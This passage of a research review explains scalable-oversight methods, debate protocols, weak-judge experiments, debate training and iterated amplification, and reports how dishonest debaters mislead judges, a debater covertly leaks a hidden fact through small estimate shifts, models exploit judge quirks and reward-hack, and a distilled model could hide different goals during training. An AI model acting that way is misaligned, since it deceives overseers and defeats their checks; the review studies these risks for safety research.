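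These guarantees have several weaknesses. They protect against dishonesty on average over many questions, not on each one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, an arrangement game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof constructs his strategy from the true answers, so nobody could run the construction, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. A July 2026 revision corrected the original definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

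Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

### Picking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be chosen, and the debate continues with that one. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

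Bob may find a mistake by picking at random, even if he doesn't know where it is. Suppose a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a mistake is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. The table extends this example to three rounds, each with the same structure.

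| What Alice claims | Fewest errors that would overturn it | Chance of picking an error in one round, % | Average number of debates needed to catch a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it, 50 needed | 17 | 26 | 59 |
| 55 of 99 papers support it, 50 needed | 6 | 11 | 770 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, 50 needed | 1 | 2 | 125,000 |
| All 99 papers support it, all needed | 1 | 1 | 970,299 |

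In the first row, about 174 debates would catch a false answer 95% of the time. An honest Alice with an acceptable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject the answer. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same question, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 final subclaims.

The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It applies to every individual question, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Alice must still be able to answer every subquestion and find an argument that is not too sensitive.

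They also proved that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for judgements without access to how people reach them. If the best way of splitting a question has sensitivity ρ at every level, any reliably correct method needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, counting Bob's own predictions of what people would say. Some classical results in complexity theory avoid such limits by using the inner workings of the procedure being checked, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for human judgement. A better protocol might instead exploit Alice's computational limits.

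### Checking a single model by rewinding it

All of these protocols rely on an honest debater to challenge a dishonest one. If both models are dishonest and neither objects to the other's lies, the judge learns nothing. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols that use a single model, which need not be truthful, but they require much more work from the verifier, the party that checks the answer.

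*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this burden by using the verifier's control over the model. The model works out a complete record of its calculation, including the human judgements it relied on. The verifier then saves the model's state, asks about one part of the record, restores the saved state, and asks about another part. The model has no memory of earlier questions, so it cannot adapt its later answers to them.

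The method requires a calculation whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the human judgements change. A false result then depends on many false judgements, so the verifier can find one by checking a random sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε. In a test that used a small image classifier in place of human judgement, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries, compared with up to 67 million to run the largest calculation directly. Checking was faster only when direct calculation needed more than about seven million queries.

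Rewinding thus removes the need for an honest opponent and adds a modest amount of work for the verifier. But someone must specify the whole calculation in advance, and the verifier must process this specification once before checking any results. The method therefore suits a fixed procedure applied to many cases better than an open-ended argument. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes anywhere that the verifier does not rewind.

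### From honest play to an honest model

The debate theorems show that honesty is a good strategy in a game, but they don't establish whether a particular trained model is honest. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketched a safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use) based on debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, explain that such safety cases need additional assumptions about training and deployment to infer honesty from success in debate.

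One necessary assumption is that training produces near-optimal play. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might become honest, forget how to refute lies, and start losing to dishonest strategies. Lies that are rarely caught are another obstacle. If a lie loses only one debate in 770, the debater is rewarded for it in the other 769, unless developers combine many debates into a single verdict.

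The judge's errors must also be limited. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate define correctness by human judgement, but real people can get even a prescribed check wrong. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, the winning strategy is to give the answer they would wrongly accept, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment on RLHF.

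The model then has to stay honest in use. If it answers without debating, the protocol does not check its answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 to keep the second model running after training and trust an answer only if that model raises no objection. The setting must also tolerate some mistakes, because prover-estimator debate allows wrong answers to a small share of questions even when training succeeds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the safety case still has many gaps.

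### What honest debaters can still reveal

A debater can win with the right answer and still use the debate to persuade the judge of something else. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a model has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It does so correctly, but it deliberately chooses evidence that also leads the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked it to assess.

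They analysed this mathematically for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates how people would judge each step. Because the rules tolerate small errors in these estimates, Alice can shift every estimate slightly up or down depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact, with almost no effect on the chance of winning. Each shift reveals very little about the fact, but the total grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, so a long enough debate reveals most of what there is to know about it.

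A partial remedy is to let Bob object when Alice's estimates lean in the same direction over many recent steps. With this rule, an honest Alice arguing for a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who makes large enough steady shifts wins less than 1% of the time. The verifier must check more steps to detect smaller shifts. The rule does not stop a debater from choosing among true pieces of evidence, as in the bridge example.

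## Debate: what experiments with weak judges have found

Unlike the debate theorems, experiments have to work with imperfect debaters and fallible judges. They also need a way to make the judge weaker than the debaters. Early successful experiments did this by letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not see.

### Debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used difficult questions from QuALITY, the set of short-story questions that Bowman and colleagues had used. For each question, two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. Most of the debaters belonged to a university debating team. The judge saw only their arguments and short, software-verified quotations from the story, and could ask questions and choose when to end the debate.

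The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge questions them. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive. Some judges were people and others were language models.

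| Debaters and judges | Debate, % correct | Consultancy, % correct | No help, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 84 | 74 | not tested |
| GPT-4 judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 78 | 80 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo judged by a model (Khan and colleagues) | 76 | 54 | 48 |

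Khan and colleagues' human judges scored close to the 89% or more expected of people who had read the story. Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but nearly all their judges started with close to 50% confidence in each answer.

In the second row, debate had no advantage because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. Human consultants misled judges mainly by holding back evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage.

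Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were by using different models and different numbers of drafts. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, so competition seemed to favour the truth, at least on these questions.

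### Finding evidence and checking reasoning

A debater who has read the story can help the judge by finding the relevant passages or by exposing faults in the opponent's reasoning. In the hidden-story experiments, the help seems to have come mostly from finding passages. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out that Khan and colleagues' judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate made no difference.

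Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, as before. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images. In these, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the gap between them was in ability. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of varying strength.

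Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. When the judge couldn't read the article, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did better still when it could read the article.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over asking the judge directly. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse with debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its result is weak evidence about supervising a stronger model.

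A judge needs little skill to use a genuine quotation that supplies a missing fact. But if it has all the facts and still cannot solve the problem, it must follow the debaters' reasoning, which a weak judge may be unable to do. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

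All of these models are now old. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their judges had little practice at judging debates, because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly. Better judges might therefore gain more from debate. But the difference in results between the two kinds of task is a good reason not to treat success with stories hidden from the judge as evidence that debate can bridge a gap in reasoning ability.

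### Why the choice of baseline matters

Forcing a consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time makes debate look better by comparison. Suppose a model answers 84% of questions correctly, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, and the judge believes whatever the consultant argues. The judge scores 50% if the researchers assign the consultant's answers at random, but 84% if the consultant defends the answer it thinks is right.

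Michael and colleagues assigned answers at random to simulate the worst case of RLHF, in which training rewards whatever sounds true, and to give the judge even odds in both conditions. But beating this kind of consultancy shows only that debate protects the judge from a persuasive liar. A supervisor with a fairly reliable model also needs to know whether debate is better than trusting the model.

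Open consultancy tests this by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues compared it with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Compared with open consultancy, open debate made the judge somewhat less accurate when the first debater had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. Because the models usually chose correctly, the judge was more accurate overall with open consultancy on the hidden-article tasks.

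Overall accuracy can be misleading here. In the example above, a judge who approves every answer is right 84% of the time, but those approvals can't train a model to prefer right answers to wrong ones. Supervision is meant to catch the wrong 16%, so a protocol with slightly lower accuracy could still produce a better training signal.

People seem to have the same difficulty with a single persuader. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if the person was unsure of the answer. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth, and supervisors who need help will often lack that confidence.

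### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on problems where the judge could see everything. It used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer the rule that transforms one grid into another. A program could check every answer, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

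One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy, the critic, read the solution and stated whether it agreed. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Neither debater had to defend a view it rejected. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The score for right answers combines the share of the judge's approvals that are correct with the share of right answers that it approves. The score for wrong answers does the same for rejections. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it rejects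 none of the wrong answers. A judge that approves 50 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but has a macro-F1 of 67%.

The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate, points | Judge checked, consultancy, % | Judge checked, debate, % |
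|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67 | 53 |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, mostly because consultancy improved. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more reliable.

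In the three pairings that benefited, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while they rejected about as many correct ones. Reducing wrong approvals is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because approving an incorrect solution teaches the model to produce more like it. The critic helped by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail.

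Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it.

Debate helps only if the critic knows something that the judge does not. Many scalable oversight proposals draw on the idea that models are better at checking solutions than at writing them. This was true of the debaters in all five pairings, but debate made no difference in two of them.

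This account fits the results, but five pairings are too few to establish it. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. Both ARC pairings benefited but only one of the three code pairings did, so the type of task may also matter.

These gains also call for caution because developers could have got labels of about the same quality by using the critic's opinion directly. In the pairings that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. A judge who checks the critic's claims would be more valuable if the critic might lie, but nobody instructed these critics to mislead.

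Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. One independent critique was therefore as useful as a debate for labelling answers, and it took less compute. This matches the earlier finding that extra rounds did not help. However, the debaters had not been trained to debate and may not have been able to use replies effectively.

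### Judges who know that the model is usually right

A real supervisor will probably know which answer the model prefers and that the model is often right. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple forms of help under these conditions in *Confirmation bias*, using questions on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on 75% of the questions.

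In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read arguments the model wrote for both answers. This setup resembles a debate with opening statements but no replies.

People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation, but the model alone was right more often. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned test showed no significant benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped when the model was wrong, which matches what Kenton and colleagues had found with model judges in open debate.

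The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each assessed GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always trusted GPT-4. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

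Neither study tested a full debate, so they don't show that debate would fail with these judges. They show how hard it is to be more accurate than a model that is right three quarters of the time. They also suggest that people can do a lot of checking and end up more confident in a wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The chatbot users may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest, which would stop working once the model knew everything they did. But harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that questioning the model was useless.

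A later experiment is more encouraging about human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). The rise on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant. The debates seem to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but comparing accuracy before and after a debate cannot show whether people would have done as well by trusting one model.

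### Letting the debaters change their minds

If weak judges struggle to settle a dispute, the models could try to settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes disagreement resolution, in which two models look for the claim on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict.

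The researchers tested this on three sets of very difficult questions. GPQA covers graduate-level science, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers more than 100 subjects at the limit of what models could answer. They kept only the 620 questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The judges were two much weaker models. In double consultancy, each of the stronger models argued for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments.

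| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, % correct | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, % correct | Average, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always trusting the better model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did about as well as picking one of the two models' answers at random, and worse than letting them argue separately. Disagreement resolution did much better on average, but still slightly worse than always trusting the better model of each pair, a rule it beat for only one pair. A supervisor might not know which model was better, but could often find out by testing both on a few questions with known answers.

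The judge contributed very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. When both models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught the error. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the figures imply this happened on about four questions in ten. On HLE, the judge was right 38% of the time after they discussed the question, compared with 57% when they argued separately.

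Jiang and colleagues assume that the models in disagreement resolution sincerely look for the right answer, whereas debate aims to make honesty the winning strategy. Disagreement resolution may be a good way to combine the knowledge of two cooperative models, but it gives the supervisor little protection if one model argues in bad faith or both share a misconception.

### Training models to debate

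The experiments described so far prompted models to debate but did not train them to do so. The original proposal was to train them, so that arguments which win by misleading the judge would become less common. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested such training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using stories hidden from the judge. The debater was a model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human judgements.

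Copies of the model debated each other, and training favoured speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. Debaters were never rewarded for helping the judge find the truth, but the judge's accuracy still rose by 4 percentage points during training. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

After training, the debaters used almost twice as many quoted words. The consultants quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from the first. The debaters' win rates with a different, untrained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the quirks of one judge. Such tricks work less well against an opponent, because the judge can compare an empty assertion with a well-supported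 one.

The debaters' replies to each other again made little difference. Averaged over all of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge seeing a case for each answer. The judge was just as accurate after one-round debates.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) measured whether training with debate made the generator more accurate and less prone to exploiting the judge, rather than how accurate the judge's verdicts were. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model provides the ratings that people provide in RLHF. The paper found that debate reduced reward hacking and that its main benefit appeared as training went on. It contrasts this with an earlier attempt at debate training, in which accuracy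 rose but reward hacking got worse.

These two results are the best reason to think that experiments with prompted debaters underestimate how well debate works. A fixed judge faces new tricks as the generator learns, and a critic that learns alongside the generator may be able to expose them. A test on a fixed set of answers cannot measure this benefit. The evidence is still thin, and Arnesen and colleagues tested only one kind of task.

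### Where debate helps

Debate has worked best when the judge could check a decisive piece of evidence directly. In the story experiments this was a verified quotation, and in the programming experiment it could be an input that made the program fail. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was correct. They expect debates in other fields to need their own sources of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

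Before relying on debate, a developer could use tasks with known answers to test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But most debaters in these experiments were models trained to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues note that this training may have made them worse at defending false answers. A more capable dishonest debater might use obfuscated arguments, which debaters had little opportunity to develop in these short debates.

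The experiments also left out much of what makes debate powerful in theory. The judge read the arguments and decided the whole question, instead of checking one small claim that the debaters had narrowed their dispute to. This may be why replies added so little and why judges who could not follow the reasoning gained little from hearing both sides.

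## Iterated amplification: building a training signal from subquestions

Like debate, iterated amplification reduces a hard question to small ones that a person can handle, but the models cooperate instead of arguing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks that people can neither do nor evaluate, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network.

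### The training loop

The method starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. To answer a question, H picks a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and H picks the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. The combination of H and several copies of X is the amplified system, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplifyᴴ(X).

X then learns to predict the amplified system's answer from the question alone, without seeing the subquestions. Researchers call this step distillation.

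X needs far more examples than a person could supply, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's part. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H and X answer questions together, and the developers record every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
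4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

H′ has an easier task than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But H's decisions depend on X's subanswers, which change as X improves, so H′ needs new examples from H throughout training.

### A worked example

One task in the 2018 experiment uses a permutation, a rule σ that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. Suppose σ moves eight numbers around a loop:

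1 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 2 → 6 → 4 → 7 → 1

So σ(1) = 5, and σ¹³(1) is the number reached from 1 after applying σ 13 times. H can look up only one value of σ at a time, but knows two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H asks X for σ⁶ twice and then applies σ once. The same rules show how H would answer the questions that went to X:

| Question | What H does | Answer |
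|---|---|---|
| σ¹³(1) | Asks for σ⁶(1) and gets 4, asks for σ⁶(4) and gets 2, looks up σ(2) | 6 |
| σ⁶(1) | Asks for σ³(1) and gets 8, asks for σ³(8) and gets 4 | 4 |
| σ³(1) | Looks up σ(1) = 5, σ(5) = 3 and σ(3) = 8 | 8 |

In the last row, H needs no help from X. The full recursion takes 13 lookups, the same as applying σ 13 times, so splitting the question saves no work by itself. The saving comes from training, because once X can give σ⁶ directly, H can find σ¹³ with two questions and one lookup. After training on such answers, X can give σ¹³ directly too.

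Unlike H, X receives the whole permutation as input. Training uses many different permutations, so X can't memorise the answers and has to learn a general way of calculating them.

### Why the target stays ahead of the model

At first X's answers are useless, and H can answer only the questions that need no help, here those about σ² and σ³. Once X has learned to answer these, the amplified system (H with X's help) can answer questions about powers from 4 to 7. X then learns to answer those, which lets the amplified system answer questions about powers from 8 to 15, and so on.

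The amplified system doesn't have to be much better than X. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, X still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so the subquestions don't have to be answerable at the same time.

Errors can accumulate, however, because the amplified system usually needs all its subanswers to be right, so X has to learn each level almost perfectly. Suppose X answers 99% of questions about σ² and σ³ correctly, each harder question needs two correct subanswers, and each further round of training loses another 1%. If the errors are independent, X's accuracy is 0.99 × 0.99², or 97%, on powers from 4 to 7. It falls to 93% on powers from 8 to 15, 86% on powers from 16 to 31, and 73% on powers from 32 to 63.

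Christiano and colleagues observed a milder form of this. At each level, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, and X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. To stabilise training, they had H′ consult an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

### The 2018 experiment

The researchers tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The last column shows how many times they consulted this program during training.

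| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is σᵏ(x)? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is x, given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all inputs that fit a pattern such as 0··1··? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
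| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The subquestions don't always have to be simpler than the original. To find the first point on a shortest path, the program asks X the same question again to get one candidate, then gets a second by asking once more or picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If both candidates are neighbours of the starting point, it asks X how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. Comparing candidates this way improves X's guesses.

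For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and took at most modestly more training steps than this direct training. Both methods needed a curriculum that moved gradually from small problems to larger ones.

Amplification mainly reduced the need for expert input. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program. Judging by the batch size and training length, X still learned from roughly tens of millions of answers, but H′ and X generated them.

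Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. Each answer required 3 to 10 calls to both X and H′, and X trained on each answer about 10 times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. A separate machine produced the answers in parallel, so training took no longer overall.

These tasks suited the method well because a few exact rules could split every question and single lookups always returned the correct value. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the messier ways people would split them. They expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of decomposition.

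They also listed two less obvious simplifications. The first was that they could choose a suitable mix of training questions in advance. The mix has to cover all the subquestions that H might ask as well as the questions of interest, because if X practised only σ¹³, it would never learn the σ⁶ that H needs. For a realistic task, the designer would have to work out a suitable mix. The second was that X learned by imitation. In many real applications, they expected to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it, which could bring back the problem of models exploiting errors in the reward.

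OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) said the work was at a very early stage and announced plans to involve real people later. More recently, *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used subquestions in training. One model splits problems into subquestions, which serve as hints when a second model fails to solve a problem. The second model then learns to solve the problem without the hints. This resembles distillation, but the training uses known correct answers, so it does not test whether amplification can work without such answers.

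### Training without an outside measure of success

Christiano compared the method with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero learns to suggest moves and to estimate who will win. Before each move, it uses both abilities to guide a 1,600-step search, which finds better moves than it would suggest without searching. Training then teaches it to suggest those moves immediately, which improves the next search. In amplification, X corresponds to the part that suggests moves, and the process of splitting questions and combining their answers corresponds to the search.

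The comparison does not extend to how each system's performance is judged. The fixed rules of Go determine a winner even if both sides play badly. Iterated amplification has no such external objective, and what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the answers.

If H forgot the extra application of σ for odd powers, H would treat σ³ as σ², σ⁶ as σ⁴, and σ¹³ as σ⁸. In the example above, X would learn that σ¹³(1) is 1 instead of 6. X would agree with the amplified system as closely as before, so nothing in training would reveal the mistake.

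Because the method needs no external objective, it is also useful for tasks that nobody knows how to score. To compare two transit systems, H has to decide how much cost matters relative to usefulness and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hoped X would learn these value judgements along with the skills for the task, so nobody would have to write the judgements into a reward function beforehand.

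Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that this process would keep producing improvements. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky imagines a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat if it runs for longer. Developers could train another network to reach the same conclusions faster, run that one for longer, and repeat. But if running the original network for longer eventually stops improving its judgement, the process only reaches that limit sooner, because no results from real games correct it. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

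### A tree of people consulting one another

In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano described the ideal that the method tries to approximate, called HCH (a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH"). A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

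If distillation were perfect, each round of training would add a level to this tree. With two subquestions per person, a tree of 20 levels contains 2²⁰ − 1 people, or about a million. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that every level requires its own training, so no real system can reach the infinite limit.

The trained model, X, learns only the final answers, not the tree of subquestions behind them, and may compute those answers in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

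HCH splits the question of safety into whether the tree of people would give good answers and whether X would be a safe approximation of that tree. On the first question, Yudkowsky argues that a system of well-meaning people can still do harm if none of them understands what the whole system is doing. They might pass around pieces of a calculation without anyone knowing its purpose, so their good intentions would not influence the result.

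Christiano replied that the argument for safety doesn't assume that good parts always make a good whole. In Christiano's view, harmful behaviour comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning a search for whatever scores best on some flawed measure. The plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. Both thought the disagreement was partly about whether intellectual work can be split up this way.

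### Distillation as a separate risk

Even if every answer from the amplified system were good, distillation would train X to match only the answers, not the intentions behind them. A model that would pursue a different goal when it had the opportunity could give the same answers during training as a model that is trying to help, and would then get the same training score. Because copies of X help to answer the questions in the next round, a model with bad intentions could also influence the training of its successor.

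Yudkowsky illustrates this with a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. Testing whether the program solves the puzzle is easy, but ruling out that it also does something unwanted, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, is much harder. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would do only what the person would do. Yudkowsky considers this the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach.

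But exact imitation may be harder than doing the task well. Yudkowsky points out that it is harder to build a Go program that plays so much like a particular master that experts can't tell them apart than to build one that beats that master. A model that can imitate people perfectly might therefore already be dangerously capable. If the imitation only has to be good enough that people can't tell the difference, the model could still do harm that they can't detect.

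An imperfect imitation may not be close to what people want. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can copy the failures almost perfectly. If it always fails, it matches the person 5% of the time, whereas stacking slowly never matches, so by many natural measures the best imitation is to fail every time. The obvious alternative is to reward the robot for achieving what the person intended, but this again requires a good measure of success.

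*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes a more speculative risk. People often make decisions by planning, so a model that imitates their decisions may also learn to plan, but get some details wrong. For example, a person might plan only for the near future, while the model learns to plan without any time limit. The post says it is very unclear how serious this is, and that the mistakes could be fairly harmless.

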